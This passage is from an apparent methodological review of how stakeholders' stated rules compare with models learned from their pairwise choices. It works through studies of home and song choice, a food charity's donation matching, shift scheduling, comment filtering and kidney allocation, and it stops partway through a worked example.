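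When Cash and Oppenheimer compared stated and inferred weights directly, the correlation was only about 0.5, both in this study and in a second study of 825 people who chose between homes, jobs, colleges or dates. Morris and colleagues reported higher correlations, but they measured something different. They calculated a correlation across features for each person, which gives people credit for knowing that size matters more than some minor feature, as is true for nearly everybody. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated a correlation across people for each feature, which shows whether people who say they care unusually strongly about commuting really do.

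The 14 choices also limited how high the correlation could go. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who always chose exactly according to their stated weights, and even then the stated and inferred weights correlated only 0.59 to 0.65. Even a perfectly self-aware person would therefore have looked quite unaware by this measure. The two kinds of weights predicted different choices in 14% to 17% of the questions for real people and only 6% to 7% for the simulated ones, so some real mismatch remains. Part of this gap may still be noise, because real people make random mistakes, unlike the simulated ones.

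All of these choices were hypothetical, as is typical of conjoint studies. Schramm (2025), in *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis*, notes that hypothetical choices are vulnerable to bias because people may choose differently when they have to live with the result.

In their review, John and Edwards describe an older field study in which job applicants rated hypothetical jobs with five features and also stated the weight they gave each feature. The researchers later checked which job each applicant took. The sample was small, with 15 experienced and 15 inexperienced applicants.

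| | Experienced | Inexperienced |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ratings, inferred weights | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Correlation with ratings, stated weights | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Job taken ranked first, inferred weights | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Job taken ranked first, stated weights | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

For experienced applicants, the inferred weights matched the ratings better, but the stated weights were better at identifying the job the person took. A method that matches survey answers better can therefore be worse at predicting later decisions. The jobs people took are an imperfect standard, though, because some of the jobs they wanted had already been filled and employers turned some applicants down. John and Edwards suggest that the stated weights may have done better simply because they were less affected by this kind of disturbance.

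Cash and Oppenheimer ran a quicker real-life test in which 220 people chose one of three songs from descriptions and then listened to all three. Only 40% most enjoyed the song they had chosen, little better than the 33% expected from guessing. People whose stated and inferred weights matched closely weren't significantly more likely to pick their favourite. But among those who picked wrongly, people with a closer match tended to lose less enjoyment (a correlation of 0.22). This correlation is weak, and the researchers had not planned to restrict the analysis to people who picked wrongly.

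### Why different weights predict the same choices

Cash and Oppenheimer's two sets of weights correlated only moderately but predicted new choices almost equally well. This is a general feature of weighted sums, because most sets of weights put cases in a similar order as long as each feature counts in the right direction. Several researchers, including the psychologist Robyn Dawes, showed in the 1970s that the exact weights often matter little. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that simple formulas predicted outcomes better than human judges, even when the formulas had random weights. Dawes and Corrigan developed the argument in 1974.

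John and Edwards give an example with four uncorrelated features whose true weights are 0.40, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18, so the first feature matters nearly twice as much as the next. A careless model gives each feature a weight of 0.25. The scores from the two sets of weights correlate at 0.944, which is the cosine of about 19 degrees. By the formula for angles between weights, the careless model agrees with the person's rule on about 89% of random pairs, even though it gives their main priority no extra weight.

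The difference is even harder to see when the person's answers are noisy. Suppose the person's true weights predict 85% of their answers, and most of the mistakes are on close pairs. If the scores and the noise are normally distributed, equal weights predict 82%. When the two sets of weights disagree, mostly on close pairs, the person sides with the true weights only about 65% of the time. It would take about 380 random test questions for the difference to reach two standard errors, far more than most stakeholders would answer.

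Two models can have similar held-out accuracy but represent quite different views, so asking only about pairs on which they disagree is more efficient. In this example, about 40 such questions would give the same evidence as 380 random ones. The person would also see the cases in which the choice of model changes who benefits.

Correlations between the weights themselves can mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating agreement. Suppose someone states weights of 30, 25 and 20 points for three features, and their choices imply 30, 15 and 0. The two sets correlate perfectly because both fall in equal steps, but the third feature has no weight in the second set, and the two rules disagree on about 17% of random pairs. Morris and colleagues partly guard against this by also reporting the average gap between stated and fitted weights, which was 0.12 to 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films on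 a scale from −1 to 1.

Weights matter more when the cases involve trade-offs. The 30-and-30 and 30-and-15 rules from the earlier example disagree on about 10% of all pairs, but on about 20% of the pairs in which each recipient is better on one feature. John and Edwards cite a proof by McClelland that removing every option that another beats on every feature makes the features strongly negatively correlated, and using equal weights can then lead to a noticeably worse choice.

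Real judgements also show that the weights can matter. When people assessed applicants for graduate school on seven features, weights inferred from their judgements explained 66% of the variation in those judgements, after a correction for overfitting. Stated weights explained 53% and equal weights 39%. In a task about student financial aid with three features, the figures were closer, at 80%, 74% and 62%. The inferred weights did best in both tasks, but the researchers tested them on the same judgements they had used for fitting, and a correction formula guards against overfitting less well than a test on new cases.

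### Applying the results to moral allocation

The calculations about weights apply to any rule that adds up points, including one that allocates kidneys or food. The findings about self-insight are less certain to carry over, partly because Cash and Oppenheimer told people to report the weights they had used, not how important they thought the features were. Someone who writes an explicit rule for an allocation algorithm is saying how the algorithm *should* decide. A person might accurately report that they gave a patient's drinking a lot of weight and still want a rule that ignores it. The mismatch between their rule and their choices would then be deliberate, and a test of self-insight would wrongly count it as an error.

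People may also be less candid about moral choices, or less aware of what drives them. Morris and colleagues warn that people may prefer not to know about social biases that influence their choices, or may not want to reveal them. People have more reason to be ashamed of preferring high-status patients than of preferring a larger kitchen. This could explain why most Moral Machine users, when given sliders, rejected the status preference that their choices had implied. But they may instead have reconsidered that preference and corrected it, and the choices alone can't show which happened.

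Consumer and clinical research also has outside standards that moral allocation lacks. A listener can say which song was best, a diamond has a price, and a doctor's diagnosis can turn out to be wrong. No later event shows that one food pantry deserved a donation more than another. A researcher could check which model better predicts a dispatcher's decisions next month, but those decisions might repeat the habits that the dispatcher wants the algorithm to avoid. The food charity's stakeholders, who built both kinds of model, had to decide for themselves which was better.

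Experience could make people better or worse at reporting their weights. The stockbrokers' stated weights matched their judgements less closely than the students' did, which suggests that a dispatcher with years of practice might describe their own priorities badly. But in the experiments of Morris and colleagues, people with more experience of choosing homes or films were neither better nor worse at reporting their weights. None of these studies tested people who regularly allocate scarce goods to others.

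Designers should also be careful about borrowing statistical methods from market research. To estimate 30 values per person from only 14 choices, Cash and Oppenheimer used a method that fills the gaps with the average of the whole sample, which moves each person's weights towards everyone else's. This does little harm when a company wants to forecast sales, but it can do harm in a model meant to represent one stakeholder. If most people in a survey care little about poverty and one pantry director cares a great deal, the director's learned model will understate that concern, and the fewer questions the director answers, the larger the understatement will be. Green and Helsen (1989), in *Cross-Validation Assessment of Alternatives to Individual-Level Conjoint Analysis*, tested two other ways of averaging across people on real data, and neither predicted better than fitting each person separately.

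## Studies in which stakeholders built both kinds of model

In the experiments on self-insight, researchers judged which weights were better, usually by a correlation or a count of correct predictions. In two studies led by Min Kyung Lee, the participants made that judgment themselves. Each participant stated a rule or a set of weights, answered pairwise comparisons, saw the results of both, and said which represented them better. Participants in the 2019 study were connected to 412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, and those in the 2021 study were shift workers. In both studies, most participants chose the model learned from their comparisons, but the study design somewhat favoured that model.

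### Building two models for the food charity

412 Food Rescue collects unsold food from donors such as grocery shops and school kitchens, and volunteers drive it to non-profit organisations that hand it out. The charity wanted to spread donations more evenly because 20% of these organisations received 70% of donations. Doing so could mean longer drives, since donors are often in wealthier areas.

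Lee and colleagues started with 23 participants, counting as one a couple who worked together. They were the three staff members who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Fifteen went on to build both models and choose between them. All three staff members stayed to the end but only two of the donors did, so the results come from people who cared enough to attend several sessions over a year.

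In the hour-long first session, each person thought aloud while answering 40 to 50 random comparisons between two possible donation recipients. The screen listed seven features of each recipient: travel time, number of clients, the neighbourhood's income, poverty rate and access to fresh food, weeks since the recipient's last donation, and number of donations in the past three months. An eighth feature, whether the donated food was a common type such as bread or an uncommon one such as meat, described the donation rather than the recipient. Anyone who cared about food type therefore got two learned models, one for each type, each based on about half of their answers.

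In the second session, also about an hour, the same people wrote a points rule. They used printed sheets for the features and gave points to different values of each feature. The instructions used 0 to 30 points as an example but set no limit. Participants then tried the rule on three to five new pairs and adjusted it if they disliked the outcome. Two asked for an extra half-hour to make further changes.

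The printed scales and worked examples may have mattered. In a study of kidney allocation, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), most participants liked the idea of giving each feature a weight after they had answered some comparisons, but in conversation they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

After writing their rules, 13 people answered another 50 to 100 comparisons at home to retrain their learned models. Before the third session, Lee and colleagues asked participants to judge the same 50 new pairs, which they used only to test both models. One staff member did not complete this test set.

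In the third session, a researcher showed each person graphs of the two models, labelled only X and Y, with the points rescaled to make the models comparable. Together they reviewed every test pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the person, and the researcher worked out the scores on paper. The person then chose the model that best represented their thinking, and was told which was which only after choosing.

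### What the learned models could represent

Lee and colleagues limited the learned models to a straight line for each feature, while people writing rules could vary the points in any way. Many of them wrote steps, and several gave medium-sized organisations the most points. A straight line can't represent either shape. Adding squared terms captured these shapes better but made predictions slightly less accurate, and accuracy kept falling as the researchers added higher powers. There was too little data to fit more flexible models. With eight features, a full fourth-degree polynomial has 494 weights, and nobody answered more than about 150 comparisons before the test.

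Learned models also tend to give some weight to features the person wants to ignore. The growth rates from the theory imply that after 100 answers from someone who errs a third of the time, each weight is typically off by about 0.1, on a scale where eight equal weights would each be 0.35. An unwanted feature can therefore easily get a quarter of an ordinary weight by chance, whereas a person writing rules on paper can just give it no points.

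### Accuracy and choice

Ten of the 15 people chose their learned model and five chose their explicit rule. The table shows the share of the 50 test answers that each model predicted, for the 14 people with complete data. The letters stand for donors (D), charity staff (F), recipient organisations (R) and volunteers (V).

| Person | Learned model | Explicit rule | Learned model's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
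| F2 | 92% | 68% | 24 |
| D2 | 86% | 68% | 18 |
| R2 | 90% | 76% | 14 |
| V1 | 90% | 76% | 14 |
| D4 | 78% | 68% | 10 |
| R1 | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| V3 | 92% | 82% | 10 |
| R3 | 78% | 70% | 8 |
| F3 | 92% | 86% | 6 |
| R5 | 94% | 92% | 2 |
| R7 | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| V4 | 78% | 82% | −4 |
| V6 | 68% | 88% | −20 |
| V5 | 56% | 80% | −24 |
| Average | 83% | 78% | 5 |

The learned model did better for ten people, worse for three and the same for one. Its average lead is only five points because it failed badly for two volunteers. The median accuracy is 88% for the learned models and 78% for the rules. With so few people and such large differences between them, the data are compatible with a true average anywhere from 3 points behind to 13 points ahead. Lee and colleagues don't claim that either method is more accurate in general.

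The choices are just as uncertain. If all 15 people had chosen by tossing a coin, the split would have been ten to five or more uneven about 30% of the time.

Two volunteers, V5 and V6, had poor learned models, but their own rules predicted their answers well. V5's learned model predicted 56% of the answers, little better than guessing, while V5's rule predicted 80% of the same answers, so V5 was following a pattern that the learned model had missed. V6's rule predicted 88%. Without the explicit rule for comparison, a designer would probably have blamed V5 for the learned model's poor result. The two volunteers' rules may have had steps or curves that a straight line can't follow, or their earlier answers may have been less consistent than their later ones. Lee and colleagues noticed that learned models tended to be inaccurate for people who said they were applying their rules inconsistently.

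No stakeholder in this study answered the same question twice, so the highest accuracy a model could reach given inconsistent answers is unknown. Some of the learned models with accuracy above 90% may have had little room to improve.

All but one participant chose between the models mainly by how closely each matched their beliefs. Some who preferred the learned model thought it balanced the features with more nuance, and some liked its smooth lines better than the steps they had drawn themselves. Four of the five who preferred their rule said it was better at including what mattered and leaving out what didn't. For instance, the learned model might give steadily more points to larger organisations when the person had no such view.

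Five people kept their rule, but only three had a rule that predicted better, so at least two kept a rule that predicted no better.

### Three people who changed or kept their minds

One of the two, R2, directed a shelter and food pantry and distrusted his own case-by-case choices. He wanted the algorithm to follow his policy even where he would have acted differently himself. A model that reproduced 90% of his choices therefore did not satisfy him, and no accuracy test based on those choices could have changed his mind.

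In the first comparisons, V1, a volunteer, had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. Writing the rule made V1 consider how many points size should get, and V1 resolved the contradiction by giving it none. V1 then used the next batch of comparisons to check whether this decision held up in other situations.

This is roughly how Lee and colleagues hoped people would use the two methods. They drew on *reflective equilibrium*, an idea from political philosophy in which a person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two agree. The early answers may also have contained something that the rule left out. V1 might have had good reasons for favouring a small pantry in one case and a large one in another, and a points rule with one line for size cannot represent them.

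F3, who made allocation decisions at the charity, prioritized different factors depending on the method. The comparisons reminded her of real dispatching, and she focused on practical matters such as travel time. When she wrote her rule, she gave more points to poverty and income. She liked the rule as a way to push herself beyond operational thinking, but she chose the model learned from her comparisons because she judged that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

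Lee and colleagues suggest that writing a rule encourages abstract thinking, while comparisons bring particular organisations to mind. Many participants found the comparisons emotional because they thought of real organisations. V1 called rule-writing "robotic", and R3 found it easier because it took the emotion out.

Another possible explanation, based on the work of Flanigan and Si, is that a question about a single donation doesn't bring out a wish to spread donations fairly, because that wish concerns the whole pattern of decisions. This explanation only partly fits F3. For every recipient, she could see poverty, income, the last donation and the recent total, and the last two show how the charity has treated each organisation so far. She could have acted on equity in every pair, but apparently gave it less weight when she pictured the actual work.

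Her two models also differed less in their decisions than in their priorities. The learned model missed four of her 50 answers and the rule missed seven, so the two disagreed on three to 11 pairs and made the same decision on at least 78% of the 50. A designer who looked only at the accuracy figures, 92% and 86%, would hardly notice that one model put travel time first and the other put need first.

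Which model should represent F3 depends on what the charity wants the algorithm for. If it wants to reproduce an experienced dispatcher's judgement, the learned model is the obvious choice. But the charity hoped to correct an uneven distribution caused by decisions made for convenience, and a model built on a dispatcher's habits could still favour convenience to some extent. F3 knew about this tension when she chose the learned model, so her choice counts as an endorsement, but of what seemed realistic rather than of the different ideal she also named.

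### What the order of the sessions does to the result

The study's design makes it hard to conclude from the ten-to-five split and the five-point lead that comparisons capture people's views better than rules do.

Every participant answered 40 to 50 comparisons before writing a rule, which probably improved the rules. Participants said the comparisons familiarised them with the problem, and some felt they had been inconsistent in the first few. Someone who assigned points without first seeing any cases would probably do worse than 78%, so the study may overstate how well explicit rules work without that practice.

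Writing the rule probably improved the learned models in turn. The 13 people who retrained their models had just spent an hour turning their views into numbers, and at least one of them, V1, deliberately applied the new rule in the comparisons that followed. Their learned models therefore reflect some of the thinking that went into the rules. The study is good evidence for using comparisons after writing a rule, but much weaker evidence for using them instead of writing one.

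Eight people left early, so Lee and colleagues could build their models only from the first comparisons. These models predicted 82% of held-out answers on average, about the same as the 83% for people who stayed. This is limited evidence that writing rules may not have made people's choices much more predictable. The two tests differ, because the 82% comes from answers given in the same session as the training data, which are usually easier to predict than answers given later.

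Most people built the learned model after the rule, which favoured the learned model. If someone's views shifted after the rule-writing session, their later test answers reflected the new views, and the rule scored lower because it was out of date. They would also recognise their current thinking more easily in the newer model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that many participants chose the learned model because they had built it last. A fairer study would let people revise their rule after the final comparisons, or reverse the order for half of them. At most 13 of the 15 participants had retrained their learned model, but the remaining two or three are too few to show whether recency determined their choice.

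### What the test and the data do to it

The test used more pairwise comparisons, the same kind of question used to train the learned models. Any habit that affects a person's answers to these questions, like F3's focus on the day's driving, will appear in both the training and test answers, so a learned model that copies the habit scores higher. The rules have to predict answers that people gave in a different frame of mind from the one in which they wrote the rules. This could explain the learned models' whole five-point lead even if they are no closer to what people believe. A test that asked people to state policies in words and checked which model followed them would presumably favour the rules.

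The same problem affects people's choices between the models, though less directly. Before choosing, people saw how well each model had matched their 50 answers and discussed the pairs it got wrong. Those who judged the models by these answers had usually seen the learned model do better. Some people, such as R2, didn't judge the models that way.

The learned models also had far more data. Each used at least 40 to 50 answers, and 13 people gave 50 to 100 more. A person writing a rule saw its results on only three to five pairs, so they could easily miss a mistake in the points, such as an income scale that outweighs everything else. If participants had been able to test their rules on 50 pairs and correct them, the 78% would probably have risen.

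The study collected more feedback through comparisons than through explicit rules, so it doesn't show which format captures a person's views better. Comparisons do have a practical advantage, because people can keep answering them at home in spare moments.

Leaving the graphs unlabelled was a sensible precaution against bias, but many stakeholders would still have recognised their own rules. Each person had written their own points by hand, and the rules often had steps, while the learned model was made of straight lines. R2 said he made his choice because he distrusted the model built from his pairwise answers, so he must have either known which model that was or given his reason after the researcher told him.

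Finally, the study did not compare the personal models with a simple one. Baharav and colleagues, who reused the food data, found that the participants' weights were fairly similar. Everyone favoured poorer areas over richer ones, and donors, recipients and volunteers tended to give roughly equal importance to everything except organisation size. A model that averaged all the participants, or one that counted every feature equally, might have predicted nearly as many of each person's answers. If so, the 83% partly reflects agreement among the stakeholders, and it is weak evidence that a model captured that person's individual views.

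Only the practice effect favours the rules. Recency, the test format and the amount of data all favour the learned models, so the five-point gap probably overstates the learned models' advantage. These disadvantages make the rules' figure of 78% more impressive. After an hour's work, people wrote rules that predicted that share of their later choices in a different format, even though this version of the task gave them almost no chance to find their own mistakes.

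### Shift workers judge their own schedules and their managers' rules

In the 2021 study by Lee and colleagues, the 25 participants worked in the opposite order, stating weights first and then making comparisons. They had shift jobs in fast food, shops, healthcare and other fields, earned $14.07 an hour on average, and were 18 to 48 years old. They used a web tool during a video call while a researcher watched and asked questions.

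Each worker built two pairs of models. One pair described the schedules they wanted for themselves. Its features were preferred shift type, total hours, weekday-only work, work on both weekdays and weekends, and two kinds of regularity. Lee and colleagues define these two kinds on a poster about the study as shifts on the same days each week and shifts on the same number of days. The other pair described how a manager should decide which worker gets a shift. Its features were reliability, performance, seniority, volunteering for unpopular shifts, and three signs of need, such as having received fewer hours than requested.

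The worker first gave each feature a level of importance. The tool dropped the features the worker considered irrelevant and built comparisons from the rest. It used a *fractional factorial design*, a planned selection of combinations that lets a researcher estimate each feature's effect without showing every possible case. The tool then fitted a model and showed the worker the model's accuracy, five example options in the model's ranked order, and the learned weights beside the stated importance levels. The worker chose which set of weights to keep.

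| | Own schedule | Fair allocation by a manager |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which schedule do you prefer? | Which worker should get the shift? |
| Features kept, on average | 5.2 of 6 | 6.6 of 7 |
| Comparisons answered, on average | 28 | 34 |
| Accuracy on held-out answers | 56% | 84% |
| Workers who chose the learned weights | 15 of 25 | 21 of 25 |

The fairness models are more relevant to an algorithm that allocates things to other people, and their results are much stronger. A 21-to-4 split would almost never happen by chance, while a split at least as uneven as 15 to 10 would happen by chance about 40% of the time.

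The paper gives the spread around these accuracies as ±0.17% and ±0.10%. Those figures can't be right if they describe differences between workers, because with about 30 answers each, luck alone would make the workers' accuracies vary by several percentage points. The intended figures are probably 17 and 10 percentage points. In that case, some workers' schedule models predicted well and others did worse than guessing, and the average of 56% isn't clearly better than chance.

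### Why fairness was easier to predict than schedules

When workers judged who should get a shift, they mostly looked first at merit (reliability and performance). If the two candidates were about equal on merit, they looked at need, and they used seniority or volunteering only when they could hardly tell the candidates apart. A weighted sum can closely imitate this order of priorities by giving the first features large weights. The workers also largely agreed with each other, so a model of the average worker might have come close to the 84%, as it might have to the 83% in the food study.

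For schedules, by contrast, almost every feature was the most important one for at least one worker. Students often wanted weekends, people with children to look after wanted weekdays, and some workers were willing to lose hours to get the right days. The shift type feature combined a shift's day, starting time and length. Whether a worker likes a five-hour shift may well depend on the day, and a single weight per feature can't express that. Lee and colleagues recommend trying non-linear models and designs that can handle such conditions.

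The workers may also have had no settled preferences. Lee and colleagues point out that many shift workers have little say over their schedules beyond giving their availability, so some had never had a reason to think about what they wanted. Someone who decides what they want halfway through 28 comparisons gives early answers that contradict the later ones. Fitting the model to both sets of answers lowers its accuracy, even though the exercise helped the worker.

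### What the workers discovered

W19, a shop worker, first rated total hours and a steady number of days per week as most important. In the learned weights, weekday-only work came first and total hours second to last. After looking at the two lists side by side, she agreed with the learned one and said the exercise had shown her that "other things were actually important to me". She planned to tell her manager.

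W4 initially thought performance was very important when allocating shifts, but came to think that the number of hours people had already received mattered a little more. More generally, among the workers who kept their learned weights, features related to need became more important, while reliability and performance became somewhat less important but still ranked highest. In the schedule models, the choice of weekdays or weekends became more important, while regularity and shift type became somewhat less important.

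The two methods agreed where workers already had firm views. Many workers' views on total hours, which determine their income, hardly changed. Views on volunteering, which few had cared much about at the beginning, also changed little.

These changes may reflect learning, but the evidence has gaps. Lee and colleagues focused their analysis of weight changes on people who had chosen the learned weights. Ten workers rejected the learned weights for schedules, and they may have thought the tool had got them wrong. Part of the shift is also probably an artefact of the scale. A feature that a worker rates at the top level can only stay there or fall, so the most valued features will tend to lose importance whatever the worker thinks.

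The tool may have influenced the workers too. W9 said he reconsidered what mattered to him after looking at the schedule the AI had given him. He may have recognised a preference he had never put into words, or he may have adopted the model's suggestion because it seemed reasonable. The study can't show which happened, because nobody received deliberately wrong weights. If workers had accepted someone else's weights about as readily as their own, the 15 and 21 choices would mean very little.

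### A weak rival for the learned weights

The learned weights were also compared with a weaker alternative than in the food study. The workers never wrote a rule, but rated the importance of each feature on a few levels before seeing any schedules. Stated weights of this kind respond least to the range of the scale. A preference for the learned weights over such ratings is therefore little evidence of how they would compare with a careful points rule.

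The two sets of weights were also presented unevenly. The worker knew which weights were learned and which were stated, and only the learned ones came with an accuracy figure and a ranked list of examples. Lee and colleagues report no accuracy for the stated importance levels, so it is unclear whether those levels would have predicted the workers' answers with more or less than 56% accuracy.

The tool also built the comparisons from the workers' stated ratings. If a worker dismissed a feature at the start, it never appeared in a comparison, so the learned model could not account for it even if it mattered to the worker's decisions. This probably had little effect, because workers kept most features.

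Across both studies, most participants built or updated the learned model last, and most people chose it in all three sets of choices. Either a preference for the latest model or a real advantage of comparisons could produce this result on its own. Reversing the order for half the participants would separate the two explanations with little extra work.

### Newer head-to-head tests

More recent studies use somewhat different tasks, but they correct some of these problems. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) tested a method in which people directly state the level they hope to reach on each objective (the soft bound) and a limit they will not go beyond (the hard bound). In its user study, this method scored higher than pairwise comparisons on a measure of utility, although the difference was only just statistically significant. Participants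 also trusted it more than pairwise comparisons or rankings.

Stating bounds also took more mental effort, which participants rated at 3.75 on average, against 2.75 for pairwise comparisons and 2.25 for ranking all the options. Part of the difference may come from unfamiliarity, since most people have compared two things before but few have set soft and hard bounds. The trust ratings go against the pattern in Lee's studies, where most people preferred the learned model. But rating a method as trustworthy is different from endorsing a model of one's own views, and this method helped people look for a good solution rather than producing a fixed rule for thousands of later cases.

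Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, ran a better-controlled test on a task further from allocation. They asked 37 people without programming experience to build personal filters for YouTube comments on political videos. Each person built one filter by labelling example comments, one by writing rules, and one by describing what they wanted to a large language model, in random order and with up to 15 minutes for each. All three filters were tested on 100 comments that the participant had labelled by hand before starting.

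Labelling examples is simpler than comparing pairs, because the person judges each item without weighing it against another. In both methods, though, a program infers the rule from individual judgements. The filters trained on labels also had an advantage that the learned models had in the food study, because they were tested on the same kind of judgement they were trained on. Yet the written descriptions generally produced the best filters, which were about as precise as the others but caught more of the comments that the person wanted removed. So a method that learns from examples doesn't always do best when the test matches its training, at least when the alternative is a language model that can interpret a plain description.

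Participants didn't agree on a favourite. They found labelling easiest when they had a strong feeling about what they disliked but couldn't define it, and rules easiest when they wanted to block a particular topic or event. Labelling took less mental effort, while rules gave them more control and made the filter's behaviour easier to understand. Participants in the food study were similarly divided between those who thought the learned model captured their nuances and those who wanted to be sure irrelevant features were left out.

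Later corrections were difficult with all three methods. Filters based on written descriptions often stopped improving within the first five minutes. When people got stuck, many began to mix the methods. Some pasted comments that the filter had misjudged into their descriptions as examples, and others rewrote their descriptions until they looked like lists of rules.

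## Interviews on whether learned models match people's reasoning

Participants in the food study compared two models of themselves, and most picked the one that seemed closer to their beliefs. But a model can match someone's choices without following the same reasoning. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about kidney allocation to learn how people make such choices. Some of these researchers then built a model meant to copy the steps that people had described.

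### Twenty people think aloud

The interviews took place online between January and July 2024. All 20 people lived in the US and had signed up through Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. The interviewers asked each person to imagine joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. They explained what dialysis involves and said that patients on it live five to ten years on average.

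Each person first said which features of a patient should count and which shouldn't. They then chose between two patients three times, explaining their reasoning as they went. The interviewers built the first pair around two features the person had just called relevant, with each patient ahead on one. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from the retest study by Boerstler and colleagues, where many people had changed their answers to them. The interviewees were also divided on these pairs, 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

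In the third pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life and had a dependant, while patient B would gain 20 years and had none. P5 struggled to decide and chose B for the extra years. P13 felt that the advantages cancelled out and chose A, who had waited longer. P14 also chose A, because 10 more years could mean leaving behind a young adult instead of a child, but added "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A survey would have recorded the same answer for P13 and P14, despite their different reasons.

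### The simplifying rules people described

Half of the interviewees used thresholds or otherwise changed how a feature's scale counted. The table shows how many interviewees described each main way of deciding, and some appear in several rows.

| What people said they did | People | Can a weighted sum represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Settled a hard case on one important feature | 8 | Roughly, if it is always the same feature |
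| Ignored a small difference on a feature that otherwise counts | 7 | No |
| Counted waiting time only from about five years | 4 | No |
| Added up points for each patient | 4 | Usually |
| Counted dependants as yes or no | 3 | No |
| Counted child dependants only if the children or the patient were young | 2 | No |

These counts are probably too low, because the interviews were loosely structured and someone who didn't mention a rule may still have used it.

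Some of the rules had a moral reason. P18 considered only whether someone had dependants, not how many, because the suffering is enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent. A weighted sum must give the second child as many points as the first. The threshold for waiting time came partly from the interviewers, since people who used it often cited the five-to-ten-year figure they had just heard. They might have chosen a different threshold after a different briefing.

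A few of the reports are weaker evidence against weighted sums than they first appear. P17 said that waiting time counted for more in the third pair than in the second because the patients were closer on everything else. The interviewers treat this as a weight that changes with the context, but P17 could have had the same impression with a fixed weight. If a gap in waiting time is always worth 6 points, it decides the case when the other features put the patient who has waited less 4 points ahead, but not when they put that patient 20 points ahead.

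It is just as hard to tell whether someone ignores a two-year gap or gives it too few points to affect the result. A researcher could test this with pairs in which one patient has a single large advantage and the other has several small ones. The small advantages can add up to a win in a weighted sum, but never for someone who ignores them. Three pairs per person are too few for this test.

### Reasons that choices don't reveal

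Interviews can also show when people weigh the same feature for different reasons. Seven interviewees used a patient's habits to predict whether the patient would look after a new kidney. Three held past drinking or smoking against the patient because they saw it as irresponsible. Both groups would tend to favour the lighter drinker, so models learned from their choices could give drinking the same weight and have the same held-out accuracy.

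The difference would matter if the hospital later added a reliable forecast of how long each transplant would last. People who considered a patient's drinking only to make that prediction would no longer need it, while people who considered it to assign blame would still want it to count. The hospital couldn't use a model fitted to the old choices to find out which group a person belonged to.

The interviewees also gave three reasons for counting time on the waiting list. Some took it as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and some thought it fair to serve whoever had waited longest. Those who took it as a sign of urgency might stop counting it if doctors could measure urgency directly.

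### Views that changed during the interview

Four of the 20 people changed their minds about whether a feature should count. P8 and P11 changed their minds about dependants when the interviewer asked for their reasons. P13 had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but began to see them as a sign of quality of life while considering the second pair. Six people expressed doubt about their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decision.

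These changes happened within a single interview, after at most three pairs. The interviewers see them as learning, and some may be. But people who have to justify a choice may also settle on whichever reason is easiest to put into words, a worry Nisbett and Wilson raised about introspection. P13's change is more convincing evidence of learning, because it went against something P13 had said earlier and came up while P13 was working through a case.

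The interviewers also asked people to rate five general descriptions of how they decide, such as going with their gut or giving each feature a priority weight. This worked less well than listening to them reason. Many people mixed up how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Copying a person's reasoning requires knowing how they decided, while writing an explicit rule requires knowing how they think the hospital should decide.

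### Views on AI

Thirteen interviewees thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight. Five expected it to be objective or impartial. P3 said following a fairly programmed computer would spare the decision-maker guilt. P8 and P10 feared AI would lack empathy, and P8 objected that AIs "don't think like me".

These answers don't show whether people would endorse a learned model of their own choices, because the interviewers asked about an AI that assists medical professionals and no interviewee saw such a model. P8's objection is about AI in general, and it might not apply to a model that did reason like P8.

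Later evidence from a larger sample also suggests that people prefer AI in a supporting role. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 302 people considered an AI that either made moral decisions or checked whether others had complied with moral rules. The average preference for AI was 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding, though opinions varied widely in both groups. Six of the kidney interviewees had suggested a similar role for AI, screening patients by criteria that people have already set.

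The study interviewed only 17 people, thirteen women and four men, who were fairly liberal on social issues as a group. The researchers recruited from the general public, so few interviewees are likely to have had a personal stake in kidney allocation. A patient on the waiting list might use fewer shortcuts, or different ones. The interviews are good evidence that such rules exist, but the counts can't show how common they are among the people whose views a hospital would want to model.

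### A model that learns a rule for each feature

Cyrus Cousins, Keswani and colleagues took up the problem in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. Their model works in two stages. In the first, an *editing rule* for each feature turns the patient's value on that feature into points. In the second, the model adds up each patient's points and converts the difference into a probability, as a random utility model does:

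P(A over B) = F([*h*₁(*a*₁) + *h*₂(*a*₂) + …] − [*h*₁(*b*₁) + *h*₂(*b*₂) + …])

Here *h*₁ is the editing rule for the first feature, and *a*₁ and *b*₁ are the two patients' values for that feature. If every editing rule is a straight line, the formula becomes the ordinary weighted sum.

The computer searches for the points for each feature value that best predict the person's answers, rather than choosing from a list of shortcuts. The only restriction is that a feature's points must always rise or always fall along its scale. A threshold appears as a jump in the points, and an ignored feature appears as a flat line. One feature can also change the editing rules for the others, so the model can represent someone who counts dependants only for young patients.

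This example adapts one of the paper's simulated people, who gives a patient one point for each decade of life gained, one for having any dependants, and one for having waited more than six years. If patients have 0, 1 or 2 dependants and waits spread evenly from 0 to 12 years, the straight lines that best fit the rules for dependants and waiting give 0.5 points per dependant and 0.125 points per year of waiting.

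| | Life gained | Dependants | Wait | Person's own rule | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 20 years | 1 | 0 years | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 2 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.5 |
| Patient B | 10 years | 2 | 6 years | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.75 |

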